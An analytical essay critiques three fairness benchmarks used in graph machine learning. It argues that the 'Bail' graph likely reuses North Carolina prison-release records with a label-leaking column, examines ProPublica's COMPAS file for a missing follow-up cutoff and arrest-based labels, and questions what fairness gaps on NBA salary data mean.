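The Bail dataset probably contains no information about bail. Agarwal and colleagues present it as data on 18,876 defendants whom American state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. But it has the same number of people and columns as an older collection, Schmidt and Witte's *Predicting Recidivism in North Carolina, 1978 and 1980* (1988), which covers people leaving North Carolina's prisons. Agarwal and colleagues do not name this collection as their source, so the connection is an inference, though a strong one. If it is right, the label records whether a person went back to prison, and one of the features nearly reveals the label.

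### The source that the NIFTY paper names

Agarwal and colleagues credit the data to Jordan and Freiburger's *The effect of race-ethnicity on sentencing* (2015), a criminology journal article. The article examines the type and length of sentences, which courts decide after bail. A library catalogue entry lists the article's data source as the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *State Court Processing Statistics, 1990-2009* (2014).

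The bureau, part of the US Department of Justice, sampled felony cases filed in May in about 40 of the country's 75 most populous counties. It did this in every even year from 1990 to 2006 and again in 2009. It followed each case until the case ended or a year had passed, and recorded the charges, the defendant's criminal history, release or detention before trial, and any sentence. These places and years are consistent with those that Agarwal and colleagues give.

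*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) uses these records to study bail. It reports 151,461 defendants in the full collection and uses a cleaned version with 47,141, all adults recorded as Black or White who were released before trial. Of these, 29.8% violated the terms of their release. Neither total is close to Bail's 18,876, although Bail could be a smaller extract.

Since August 2011, researchers have had to apply for the court data, explain why they need it, show documents from an ethics review and sign a data use agreement. Agarwal and colleagues put all their data in a public code repository, which is hard to reconcile with those terms if Bail came from the court data. The court data could still be the source, because older copies may be in circulation. The repository's introductory page has no codebook or list of columns that would settle the question.

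### What is the label supposed to mean?

Agarwal and colleagues describe the label in three ways. In their introduction, the task is to decide whether a defendant should be released on bail, although everyone in the data had already been released. In their description of the data, the choice between "bail" and "no bail" depends on whether the person is likely to commit a violent crime. In the appendix, the model predicts who is more likely to commit "a violent or nonviolent crime" after release.

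Whether a defendant belongs in the "bail" group depends on what the label means. Suppose a defendant gets bail and is then caught shoplifting. The defendant belongs in the "bail" group if only violent crime counts, but with those who reoffended if any crime counts. If the label is about what a court should decide, the later offence does not determine the right label, because a judge might reasonably release somebody who poses a small risk of shoplifting.

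Two slightly earlier papers on recourse, meaning changes a person could make to get a better prediction from a model, seem to describe the same data. Himabindu Lakkaraju co-wrote both, as well as the NIFTY paper. In *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) use 18,876 defendants from "an anonymous county", each labelled high or low risk. In *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) use bail outcomes from two state courts between 1990 and 2009, and credit them to Schmidt and Witte (1988). A work from 1988 cannot contain events from 1990 or later, so either the dates or the credit must be wrong.

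The descriptions compare as follows:

| Description | People | Place and period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawal and Lakkaraju | 18,876 defendants | an unnamed county | high or low risk |
| Ross and colleagues | defendants | two state courts, 1990–2009 | "bail outcomes" |
| Agarwal and colleagues, main text | 18,876 defendants released on bail | US state courts, 1990–2009 | likely or unlikely to commit a violent crime |
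| Agarwal and colleagues, appendix | the same | several state courts, 1990–2009 | violent or nonviolent crime after release |
| Schmidt and Witte | 9,327 and 9,549 released prisoners | North Carolina, 1977–78 and 1979–80 | return to prison |

On their project page, *Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues still describe the people in the data as defendants released on bail. The page includes laboratory news from as late as November 2026.

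### The numbers match North Carolina's prison records

Schmidt and Witte wanted to predict how long released prisoners would stay out of prison. The North Carolina Department of Correction gave them records of everyone released in two twelve-month periods, July 1977 to June 1978 and July 1979 to June 1980. Schmidt and Witte removed 130 defective records from each period, which left 9,327 people in the first file and 9,549 in the second. The total is 18,876, the same as the number of people in the Bail graph.

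Each file has the same 19 variables:

| Variables | What they record |
|---|---|
| WHITE, MALE, AGE, MARRIED, SCHOOL | race, sex, age in months, marital status, years of schooling |
| ALCHY, JUNKY | a serious alcohol problem, use of hard drugs |
| PRIORS, FELON, PROPTY, PERSON | number of earlier imprisonments; whether the latest conviction was for a felony, a crime against property or a crime against a person |
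| TSERVD, RULE, WORKREL, SUPER | months served, prison rules broken, participation in work release, supervision after release (such as parole) |
| RECID | whether the person returned to a North Carolina prison |
| TIME | months from release to return |
| FOLLOW | months from release to April 1984, when the department's records were searched |
| FILE | which of the study's samples the person belongs to |

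Agarwal and colleagues report 18 features, which is the number of variables that remain if RECID is the label. Race must be one of the 18, because their method changes the race value among a person's features and checks whether the prediction changes. The count is therefore consistent with their having removed only the label.

The best evidence that the two datasets are related is that they have exactly the same number of people. That match alone could be chance, but they also have matching numbers of columns, and a paper with a shared author credits its bail data to the researchers who compiled the other dataset. It is unlikely that all of this is coincidence. The "two state courts" that Ross and colleagues mention may be a garbled reference to the two North Carolina files.

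Machine-learning researchers already had these records. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) tests explanations of model predictions on a dataset called "recidivism" and correctly says that the people in it left North Carolina prisons in 1978 and 1980. The two recourse papers belong to the same field, so Agarwal and colleagues could have got the files from other machine-learning researchers, with the wrong description attached at some point, though this route is only a guess.

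Anyone with the graph's data file can test the match, starting with the column names. In code for loading the graph, the race column is reportedly named WHITE and the label RECID, the names that Schmidt and Witte chose. The counts in their codebook provide a more exact test. The FILE column should contain the value 1 for 2,975 people, 2 for 7,382 and 3 for 8,519. FOLLOW should lie between 70 and 81 for 9,327 people and between 46 and 57 for the other 9,549. Matching counts would leave no reasonable doubt about the source, while a mismatch would make the case for North Carolina much weaker.

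### What would the records then mean?

The people in the graph would be former prisoners, not defendants awaiting trial. Several features, such as the number of months served for the charge and the number of prison rules broken during that time, make sense only for former prisoners, because a judge setting bail could not know them yet.

The label would mean that a person returned to a North Carolina prison before April 1984. People who committed another crime but were never caught, were only fined, or went to prison in another state would count as not having returned. The files do not give the reason for a return, so nobody can separate violent from nonviolent reoffending. The PERSON column identifies crimes against a person, but only for the conviction that led to the original sentence.

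The label also covers different lengths of time in the two files. People in the first file were followed for 70 to 81 months after release, and people in the second for 46 to 57. A return to prison five years after release would therefore count in the first file but not in the second.

The WHITE column is 0 for Black people and 1 for everybody else, including a small number of Native American, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. A gap on this column is therefore a difference between Black people and all others. This is close, but not identical, to the Black–White comparison that graph papers report.

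RECID is 1 for a person who returned to prison. If researchers use it unchanged as the label, the equal opportunity gap (ΔEO) compares the groups among people who returned, although the name "bail" for the positive label would suggest a comparison among people who did not return.

Missing data may be a larger problem for anyone training a model. Of the 18,876 people, 8,519 (45%) lack at least one variable. Schmidt and Witte put them in a separate sample, marked by a 3 in the FILE column. For everyone in this sample, the alcohol and drug columns contain a zero that Schmidt and Witte call "meaningless". A missing number of earlier imprisonments appears as −9, and missing schooling as 0 years. A graph with 18,876 people must include these records, so unless Agarwal and colleagues replaced the placeholder values, the data used to train a model would show a negative number of earlier imprisonments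 for some people and no history of drug use for many more.

### One column nearly reveals the answer

TIME is the number of months between a person's release and return to prison, so it is meaningful only for people who returned. Schmidt and Witte explain that for everybody else, the column usually contains a zero and occasionally the length of the follow-up period. People who returned within the first half month also have a zero, because the values are rounded.

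This creates label leakage, which occurs when a feature reveals the answer because it was recorded after the outcome or derived from it. Consider four invented people:

| Person | FOLLOW | TIME | Returned to prison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 14 | yes |
| B | 52 | 0 | no |
| C | 72 | 72 | no |
| D | 50 | 0 | yes, after ten days |

A simple rule predicts a return whenever TIME is above zero and below FOLLOW. It is right about A, B and C, and wrong only about D. The rule ignores age, criminal record and any other factor that might help explain why people return to prison. It would also be useless in practice, since nobody knows at release how many months will pass before a person returns.

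The feature count suggests that TIME is in the graph. If Agarwal and colleagues had removed both TIME and the label, they would have 17 features, unless they added another. Their models also separate the two outcomes well on Bail, which suggests the same thing. Five standard graph neural networks have AUCs between 81.3% and 91.3%, and the best result with NIFTY is 92.4%.

Shirvaikar and Lakshminarayan (2020) got much worse results in *Social Determinants of Recidivism*, which used the North Carolina records without TIME. They kept the 10,357 people with complete records and also left out FOLLOW, FILE, race and work release. The best AUC among four standard methods was 69%. The best accuracy was 66%, on data they had balanced so that always guessing the more common outcome would be right at most 55% of the time.

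Clarke and Crum (1985) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Returns to Prison in North Carolina, May 1985*, using the same 9,549 releases from 1979–80. They followed people for 29 months, added up any new prison sentences and used regression models to test how well the available information predicted them. The models did no better than predicting that nobody would return.

The features may still have contained some information, because a model that predicts the same outcome for everyone can still rank people by risk fairly well, and so have a good AUC. Clarke and Crum also counted only sentences for new crimes and followed people for a shorter time. Their study is evidence that return to prison was hard to predict from these records, but the AUC of 69% is the better comparison for the graph results.

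Better methods are unlikely to explain a difference of more than 20 points. Shirvaikar and Lakshminarayan tried random forests and support vector machines, which can learn complicated patterns, and neither had a higher AUC than logistic regression. Of the five columns they left out, TIME is the only one that directly encodes the outcome. Missing values might explain part of the difference, since the graph includes people whom Shirvaikar and Lakshminarayan excluded, but missing values would normally make prediction harder.

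A similar problem may affect their results for California, where the AUC was 92%, compared with 72% on ProPublica's Florida data and 68% on data from Michigan. One of the California features records whether a person went five years without an arrest at some point in the tracking period. If that period includes the years after release, this feature also leaks the label.

One objection to the leakage explanation is that a model that made full use of TIME should have an AUC close to 100%, yet the graph networks reach only about 90%. Averaging over neighbours could account for much of the shortfall. People in the Bail graph have 34 neighbours on average, and a simple average gives the TIME of a person with 34 neighbours a weight of only 1 in 35. GraphSAGE, which processes a person's own features separately from those of the neighbours, had the highest AUC of the five standard networks, at 91.3%,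 against 86.5% for the GCN. We would expect this if averaging obscured TIME, but it would also happen if only the other features were more useful without averaging.

The cleanest test is to delete TIME, recompute the edges, retrain the same models and see whether the AUC falls to around 70%. The edges need recomputing because Agarwal and colleagues connected people with similar records, and TIME may have helped determine who counted as similar.

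### What leakage does to the fairness scores

If a column contains the label, a model that uses it behaves like a perfect predictor. In Bail, a perfect predictor would have a ΔEO of zero and a statistical parity gap (ΔSP) of about 7.5 points. Neither number would then measure how the model treats Black people when it has to predict the outcome from their histories.

The published gaps don't show clearly whether this happened. Three of the five standard networks had a ΔSP within about a point of 7.5, but GraphSAGE, the most accurate of the five, had only 1.8 points.

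Leakage can also distort how much accuracy a model appears to lose when it is made fairer. When Agarwal and colleagues added NIFTY to the GCN, ΔSP fell from 8.5 to 3.2 points and the AUC fell from 86.5% to 81.4%. If the AUC fell because the modified network made less use of TIME, a court or parole board could never have had the lost accuracy. The real loss from reducing ΔSP could be larger or smaller, and only an experiment without TIME can measure it.

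TIME also affects comparisons between methods, even though every method receives the same features. A method that preserves a person's own TIME will look accurate, and one that blurs or suppresses it will seem to sacrifice a lot of accuracy for fairness. The methods may rank differently on data where no single column reveals the label.

The North Carolina files could still make a usable benchmark. They cover nearly everyone released from the state's prisons in the two periods, and Schmidt and Witte define every column. A researcher would need to keep the 10,357 complete records, choose one follow-up length for both groups of prisoners, use TIME to work out who returned within it, and then remove TIME, FOLLOW and FILE. The task should then be called predicting a return to prison, and an AUC near 70% would be more believable than one near 90%.

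## What does the COMPAS data measure?

The label in the COMPAS dataset records whether a person went to jail on a new charge within two years of a risk assessment, not whether the person committed another crime. The most widely used file also contains about a thousand too many reoffenders. Researchers can still use the data to compare how well algorithms predict new arrests, but not to find out which algorithm would treat defendants more justly.

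### How ProPublica built the file

ProPublica chose Broward County because it is large, uses COMPAS scores when deciding whom to release before trial, and is in a state with strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office supplied the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists kept the scores of the 11,757 people assessed before trial and discarded those from parole, probation and other stages.

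To find out who reoffended, they downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, dated up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website. They matched these to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Typing errors in the records caused some false matches, and a check of 400 random cases found 15 errors (3.75%). Jail and prison records showed how long each person had spent in custody.

A person counts as a recidivist if they were booked into jail within two years for an offence committed after the one that led to the assessment. The journalists left out traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances and arrests for missing a court date. They chose two years because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, says in its practitioners' guide that the score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony within that time.

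*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) traces how the file shrank from there. The journalists found no case or arrest information for 719 people, and for no clear reason they also dropped the 756 people with the highest ID numbers. The two groups overlap, and removing both left 10,331 people. The journalists then removed people with less than two years of follow-up to get the 7,214 rows that most researchers know. For its regressions, ProPublica used a smaller sample of 6,172, which also leaves out people whose assessment the journalists could not link to a charge within 30 days.

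The ages are slightly wrong too. Barenstein points out that the journalists calculated them as of April 2016, when they collected the data, rather than as of the assessment one to three years earlier. Some people who were under 25 when a court had to decide about them are therefore listed as 25 or older.

### Why the scores caused a dispute

COMPAS gives each person a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" and checked them against whether each person later faced a new charge. Among people with no new charge, 44.8% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a higher-risk score. Among people with a new charge, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants scored below 5.

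Northpointe disputed the analysis in a letter to ProPublica, arguing mainly that a higher-risk score meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with such a score reoffended. Many later works, including *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), conclude that both sides were right, because the two measures cannot both be equal across groups when the groups' base rates differ.

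For example, suppose there are two groups of 100 people. In each, a score flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. If the first group has 50 reoffenders, the score flags 30 of them and 20 of the 50 people who do not reoffend, or 40%. If the second group has 40 reoffenders, the score flags 24 of them and 16 of the 60 people who do not reoffend, or only 27%.

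*Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof of the general result. Let p be a group's rate of reoffending. On a scale from 0 to 1, let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. If the group's average score equals p, then x(1 − p) + yp = p, which rearranges to x(1 − p) = (1 − y)p. If x and y are the same for both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both groups only when x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction.

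This conflict made the file an obvious test case for new definitions of fairness.

### The missing cutoff

Knowing whether someone reoffended within two years requires two years of records. The records end on 1 April 2016, so the two-year file should not include anyone assessed after 1 April 2014. Barenstein plotted the assessment dates and found 998 people in the file who were assessed after that date, all of them recidivists.

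Someone assessed in September 2014 has 19 months of records. The journalists kept the row if a new charge appeared in those months, because the person had reoffended within two years, and removed it if none appeared, because the records didn't cover the other five months. The mistake is easy to make because each choice seems reasonable by itself, but together they leave only reoffenders among the people assessed in the last nine months of 2014.

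The table shows what changes when the cutoff applies to everyone. Some of the percentages are calculated from Barenstein's counts.

| | Original file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Reoffended within two years | 3,251 (45.1%) | 2,253 (36.2%) |
| Black defendants who reoffended | 51.4% | 42.8% |
| White defendants who reoffended | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| Black defendants with a higher-risk score who reoffended | 63.0% | 54.6% |
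| White defendants with a higher-risk score who reoffended | 59.1% | 48.6% |
| Black non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| White non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Accuracy of COMPAS | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of predicting that nobody reoffends | 54.9% | 63.8% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the correction removes no one who did not reoffend. The share of reoffenders with a low score also barely changes, since the 998 extra people had much the same scores as the other reoffenders. Northpointe's defence becomes a little weaker, because the gap between the groups in the share of people with a higher-risk score who reoffended grows from about 4 points to 6. Northpointe used the faulty file in its reply and did not notice the problem.

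The last two rows matter most for benchmarking. COMPAS is about 10 percentage points more accurate than a rule that predicts nobody will reoffend in the original file, but only 2 points more accurate in the corrected file. A new model with 67% accuracy therefore looks useful on the original file but hardly worth having on the corrected one.

The correction probably affects comparisons between algorithms less than it affects accuracy, because the individual labels are correct and every algorithm trains on the same mixture of people. But that mixture contains too many reoffenders, so a model trained on it will overestimate everyone's risk. This pushes people over the threshold for a positive prediction and can change the statistical parity gap (ΔSP). A model given the assessment date can also use it to predict reoffending, because everybody in the data who was assessed after the cutoff reoffended.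 Deleting the 998 rows avoids both problems.

### Does a new arrest mean a new crime?

The label itself cannot be repaired this way. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should stop using COMPAS as a general fairness benchmark. Its first objection concerns construct validity, or how well a recorded variable measures what it is taken to represent. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the file records whom the police arrested, which also depends on where officers patrol and whom they stop. Even arrests for violent crime, which some researchers had proposed as an unbiased measure, vary with race in ways that offending alone may not explain.

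Bao and colleagues add that the label covers the wrong crimes and the wrong period. In American law, flight and violent crime are among the few dangers that justify detention before trial, but the general label includes any misdemeanour that leads to a jail booking. In ProPublica's separate count for violent crime, only 736 of 6,454 people (11%) reoffended. A pretrial assessment is also meant to apply only until the case closes, but the label includes arrests long afterwards.

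It might seem that a comparison of two algorithms would be safe, since both face the same faulty label. An invented example shows that it isn't. Suppose 40 people in each of two groups of 100 commit a crime, and the police arrest 30 of those in the first group and 20 in the second. One model predicts exactly who will be arrested, and another predicts exactly who will commit a crime:

| | Predicts arrests | Predicts crimes |
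|---|---|---|
| People flagged in each group | 30 and 20 | 40 and 40 |
| ΔSP | 10 points | 0 |
| Accuracy according to arrest records | 100% | 85% |
| Accuracy according to actual crimes | 85% | 100% |

The second model predicts crime better, but a researcher with only the arrest records would conclude that it gives up 15 points of accuracy for equal treatment. The objection therefore doesn't affect comparisons of how well algorithms predict arrests, but it means that arrest records can't show which algorithm predicts crime better or how much accuracy is lost by making a model fair.

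In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) apply causal methods to the real COMPAS data to separate bias in the dataset from bias that a model adds, and find both. They then impose common fairness constraints and argue that the resulting loss of accuracy does not make the public less safe, because accuracy is measured against biased arrest records.

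Their argument shows that nobody can use this file to measure how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer, but it does not show that the loss is zero. If the police caught offenders in both groups equally often and the groups offended at different rates, the loss would be real. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that there is no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested, so nobody can tell from the file how close this is to the truth. They also call the file the training data of COMPAS, but Barenstein points out that Northpointe developed the score on private data. The file therefore can't be used to measure how much bias the score inherited from that data.

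### Race, criminal history and missing people

The race column comes from the sheriff's office. It treats Hispanic as a race rather than an ethnicity and has no category for Pacific Islanders. Bao and colleagues cite a study of other criminal justice records in which officers described the same people inconsistently, except for people they had recorded as Black.

Random errors in the race column would make gaps look smaller than they are. If two groups are the same size and 10% of each are recorded under the wrong race, a true gap of 20 points would be measured as 16. The gaps of two competing algorithms would shrink in the same proportion, so their order would not change. Errors that follow a pattern, such as errors that mainly affect people with long criminal records, could change the order. Comparisons of algorithms are therefore fairly robust to this objection, unlike the reported size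 of a gap.

Criminal history is a harder problem because heavy policing produces both the earlier arrests, which are a feature, and the new arrests, which are the label. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans who learned a good deal from a white man's three earlier arrests but little from a Black man's, because the police arrested Black men for trivial things all the time. An algorithm that discounted such arrests might predict crime better, but it would probably lose accuracy on the COMPAS data, where the biased feature is good at predicting the biased label. The benchmark therefore favours algorithms that use the bias, even when the algorithms being compared have the same features.

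Earlier research found that recidivism models rely heavily on age and prior offences. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) therefore proposes a test of whether such a model predicts new arrests better than it predicts whether someone is under 25. A model that failed this test would be hard to defend as a measure of risk, even if the gap between racial groups was small.

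The sample also leaves people out. It includes only those whom the police arrested and the county assessed, and people in custody have little chance to be arrested again. ProPublica subtracted time in jail when it measured the two years, but people who spent most of the period there could still drop out. If courts detained mainly people with high scores, the file has too few of them, which makes it harder to judge how well any score works. (Outcomes that exist only for people who received a particular decision are called selective labels.)

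The scores may have influenced the outcomes. Barenstein cites research finding that judges sometimes relied on COMPAS when they set bail, and that longer detention affects whether people reoffend. Researchers can still rank two algorithms on the people in the file, but the ranking might differ among all people arrested in Broward County, or after a change in bail policy.

### What would a court do with the result?

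Finally, Bao and colleagues object to treating a smaller gap on COMPAS as advice to courts. A risk score alone does not determine who is detained. Officials decide which scores count as high, and the estimated chance that a "high-risk" person will be arrested again ranges from 10% to 42% across American tools. Judges can then ignore the recommendation, and some studies suggest they do so more often for Black defendants. An algorithm with equal error rates could therefore lead to unequal detention or to no change.

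This objection affects a comparison of algorithms only when a paper treats a high-risk prediction as the desirable outcome. Bao and colleagues report that papers sometimes do this merely because reoffending is coded as 1. The equal opportunity gap (ΔEO) then compares how often reoffenders in each group get a high-risk score. For COMPAS's own scores in the original file, the rates are 72.0% for Black reoffenders and 52.3% for white reoffenders, so ΔEO is about 20 percentage points. By this measure, Black reoffenders have more "opportunity", although courts are more likely to detain them.

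If not reoffending is the positive label instead, ΔEO is about 21 points and measures the disparity ProPublica criticized, that Black defendants who did not reoffend were less likely to get a low score. The two numbers are nearly the same, but a method that reduces the first does not necessarily reduce the second.

### Can researchers use COMPAS only as a technical comparison?

Zehlike and colleagues accept the critique's points and say that they report COMPAS results "only as a technical comparison" with the earlier work they build on. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) also acknowledges heavy criticism of the dataset and uses it only to compare its method with previous ones.

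This is a reasonable defence of a modest claim. If two methods receive identical data and reach the same accuracy, but one has a smaller gap by more than the variation between training runs, that method has done better at a well-defined task. It is a weaker reason for choosing COMPAS in the first place, because each new comparison gives later researchers a reason to use it too. Bao and colleagues describe how conferences encourage this. Authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment that reviewers request, so they use whatever free dataset is available, and leaving out a familiar benchmark can get a paper rejected.

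The technical comparison can also be uninformative. Zehlike and colleagues tested a method that adjusts existing scores to strike a chosen balance between three fairness criteria. On COMPAS, it moved very few people across the line between low and higher risk. In the results by sex, only people with a score of 5 changed category, and three of the four settings produced identical figures for them. The original scores were so inaccurate in the middle of the range that the researchers recommended abandoning the model, and called it futile to turn random guessing into "fair random guessing". The settings differed much more clearly in their experiments on artificial data.

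The technical claim is also hard to separate from the legal one. The same paper discusses how courts might use the method to balance wrongful detention against wrongful release, but it says that this assumes adequate data, and it takes no position on whether courts should use such tools.

Bao and colleagues would prefer well-designed simulations for papers that only need an example. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, partly follows this approach. It draws equal samples by sex, race and outcome from the COMPAS data, then copies each criminal history across the groups so that base rates are equal by design. Any difference in how participants treat the groups then comes from the participants or the AI's advice, not the records. The drawback is that the cases no longer describe the defendants of Broward County.

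Other recent papers avoid some of these faults by using the original data to study different questions. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) examines whether race, sex and age affect the COMPAS score rather than predicting arrests, so the missing cutoff and the arrest label matter little, though prior arrests still matter. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) studies how long people took to reoffend, using data on around 10,000 defendants. Methods for such data can count each person for as long as the records last, so they do not need a two-year cutoff. Barenstein used this kind of analysis and found a two-year recidivism rate of 34% for the full sample, close to the corrected figure of 36.2%.

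### Which problems would another recidivism dataset share?

The missing cutoff, the wrong ages and the unexplained loss of 756 people are specific to ProPublica's file. A researcher with another dataset should still check that reoffenders and everyone else were followed for the same length of time, because a table of features and labels would not reveal a difference.

Most of Bao and colleagues' critique applies to many other datasets too. Any dataset built from official records counts only the offences that the authorities discovered and acted on. Using convictions or returns to prison instead of arrests does not help, because those outcomes depend on the decisions of prosecutors, judges and parole officers as well as the police. The Bail graph was probably built from North Carolina prison records, which have this problem too. Bao and colleagues note that people on parole are under closer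 supervision, and that a return to prison for breaking parole rules can hide whether they would have committed a new crime.

Records of earlier arrests and race raise the same doubts in other places, though the size of the errors will vary with local policing. Some researchers get a fuller count of crimes by combining official records with interviews in which people report their own offending. These interviews are expensive, need ethical approval and depend on honest answers. The COMPAS file contains no such interviews.

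## What would unfairness mean in the NBA data?

A fairness gap on the NBA data means a model predicts high pay for US and overseas players at different rates. It does not show that teams underpay either group, and nobody's salary depends on the prediction. The data is more useful for studying how links between people affect a model, because the links come from a real social network.

### Where the players and links come from

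Noah Gift, a software engineer, compiled the table of players to compare their performance with their influence on social media. Domino Data Lab's *Techniques for Collecting, Prepping, and Plotting Data* (2019), an excerpt from Gift's book, describes the process. Gift started with the 2016–17 roster and added salaries from the sports network ESPN and data from Wikipedia and Twitter, partly by pasting figures from websites into Excel. One of Gift's questions was whether salary correlates with performance on the court. A conference listing from O'Reilly also includes the question of whether salary correlates with performance on social media. Neither source mentions discrimination.

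Dai and Wang added the links using Twitter's official API. They removed anyone with no links, so players who did not use Twitter are missing. The ratio of US to overseas players among the remaining 403 is 2.77 to 1, which works out to 296 US players and 107 overseas players.

The label records whether a player's salary is above the median, so about half the players should have the positive label. But Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report that only 39.5% do, or about 159 players. Missing salaries may explain this. Dai and Wang drew their test players from those with both a label and a nationality, which suggests that some players lacked one or the other. If 159 is half of the players with a known salary, about 85 have no salary in the data. It is worth checking whether the graph labels these players as low earners, because a model would then learn wrong labels.

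### How many links are there?

Papers give three different numbers of links for what seems to be the same graph:

| Links reported | Where | What the number probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,621 | Liu and colleagues, and Qian and colleagues before them | pairs of connected players |
| 21,242 | Subramonian and colleagues, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues | the same pairs, each counted twice |
| 16,570 | Dai and Wang | follows, counted separately in each direction |

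The first two numbers are compatible, since 21,242 is exactly twice 10,621. *Networked Inequality* (Subramonian, Sagun and Sun, 2024) also reports an average of 52.71 links per player, which is 21,242 divided by 403 players. Its total therefore counts each link twice, once for each player it joins.

The third number is harder to explain. Dai and Wang count 12,169 links within the nationality groups and 4,401 between them, a total of 16,570. On Twitter, one player can follow another without being followed back. If 16,570 is the number of follows, then 5,949 pairs of players follow each other and another 4,672 pairs have a follow in only one direction, for 10,621 connected pairs. This is an inference from the totals, because Dai and Wang do not say how they counted.

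It would also settle what a link means. Subramonian and colleagues write that players are connected if they "follow each other", but on this reading only 56% of the connected pairs do. In the rest, a link might join a star to a newcomer he doesn't follow back, and a standard GNN would treat the link as mutual.

### What happened when Dai and Wang added the links?

Dai and Wang's comparison of an MLP with a GCN included two more models that use the links. They trained each model on the labels of only 100 NBA players, tested it on half of the players, and averaged the results of five runs:

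| Model | How it uses the links | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | not at all | 63.6% | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| MLP with DeepWalk | as extra features describing each player's position in the graph | 66.1% | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| GCN | averages over neighbours | 71.2% | 7.9 | 17.8 |
| Graph attention network | averages, with learned weights for each neighbour | 71.9% | 10.2 | 15.9 |

The two networks that average over neighbours are the most accurate and have by far the largest equal opportunity gaps (ΔEO). Dai and Wang report only the size of each gap, so we can't tell which group the model favoured. Changing the predictions for just two or three highly paid overseas players in the test set would shift the gap by as much as the difference between the GCN and the MLP.

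The statistical parity gap (ΔSP), by contrast, is largest for the MLP with DeepWalk, which does no averaging. This suggests that a player's position in the network reveals something about his nationality even before a model averages his features with those of other players.

Jiang and colleagues found that links tend to join players of the same nationality. However, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report that 50.8% of links join players with the same salary label, slightly less than the 52% expected by chance. It is therefore not obvious why averaging over neighbours makes the GCN better at predicting pay.

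Later papers report similar accuracy but different values of ΔEO. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 65.4% with an MLP to 72.1% with a GCN, while ΔEO rose from 5.8 to 10.6 points and ΔSP hardly changed. Liu and colleagues report a GCN with an accuracy of 72.8% and a ΔEO of only 4.1 points, close to the 3.3 points in the 2024 retest by Qian and colleagues. The original ΔEO of 17.8 points is the highest of the four, so a paper that quotes it alone will exaggerate the problem.

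### What determines a player's salary?

An NBA player's salary depends on league rules as well as on how well he plays. A salary cap limits what each team can spend, and an agreement with the players' union sets many of the details. Players chosen in the first round of the annual draft start on a fixed pay scale based on how early they were picked, and they can stay on it for four seasons. After that, a player's maximum salary rises with his years in the league, from roughly 25% of the cap for players with up to six years to 30% for those with seven to nine and 35% for those with ten or more. The minimum salary also rises with experience.

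Under these rules, a player's pay may not match his performance. Giannis Antetokounmpo, who is Greek, was already one of the best players in the league in 2016–17, but he earned about $3 million because he was in the last year of his rookie contract. A year later he earned about $22 million. A model given only his statistics would be unlikely to predict such different salaries.

The rules can also create a gap between nationalities even when teams treat everyone alike. Suppose a league has 300 US players and 100 overseas players, and 60 of the US players and 40 of the overseas players are on rookie contracts that pay less than the median. Two thirds of the remaining players in each group earn more than the median, which is 160 US players (53% of all US players) and 40 overseas players (40%). A model that predicted every salary correctly would have a ΔSP of 13 points, although players with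 the same experience have the same chance of earning more than the median.

The real groups differ much less. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report a correlation of −0.025 between the label and nationality, or a gap of about 3 points in base rates, with overseas players slightly ahead. Teams could still be paying the two groups unfairly. If teams recruit only the best players from abroad, overseas players should earn more than average, and similar pay could mean that they are underpaid.

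Finding out whether teams underpaid overseas players would require comparing players with similar performance, experience and contracts. ΔSP ignores all three. ΔEO compares players who have the same label, but here the label is based on pay. Even if teams underpaid overseas players, a model that predicted every label correctly would have a ΔEO of zero.

The label also discards most of the information about pay. A player who earns slightly more than the median gets the same label as one who earns $30 million, so a large difference in pay among stars would not show up. An economist studying discrimination would use the salaries themselves.

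### Does the prediction decide anything?

A positive prediction in lending could lead to a loan, but in the NBA data it is a guess about a salary that a team has already agreed to pay. Many players signed their contracts years before the 2016–17 season, so the model uses their performance to predict salaries that were set earlier. If it wrongly classes an overseas player as poorly paid, he loses nothing, so the errors that equal opportunity compares don't deny anyone an opportunity.

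A team might train a model on past salaries to decide what to offer a player, and if the model undervalued overseas players, they could get worse offers. The team would want to predict the dollar value of the player's next contract, and would have to account for experience and the league's limits on pay. A model that sorts current salaries into high and low makes a different prediction, so its gap between overseas and other players is weak evidence of how the team's model would treat them.

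### The case for using it anyway

The lack of consequences is also an advantage, because researchers can test a method on NBA players without suggesting that a court or a bank should adopt it. Subramonian and colleagues used the NBA graph and say they avoid datasets that enable "carceral technology", such as the Recidivism graph. The players are also public figures whose statistics and salaries are widely available.

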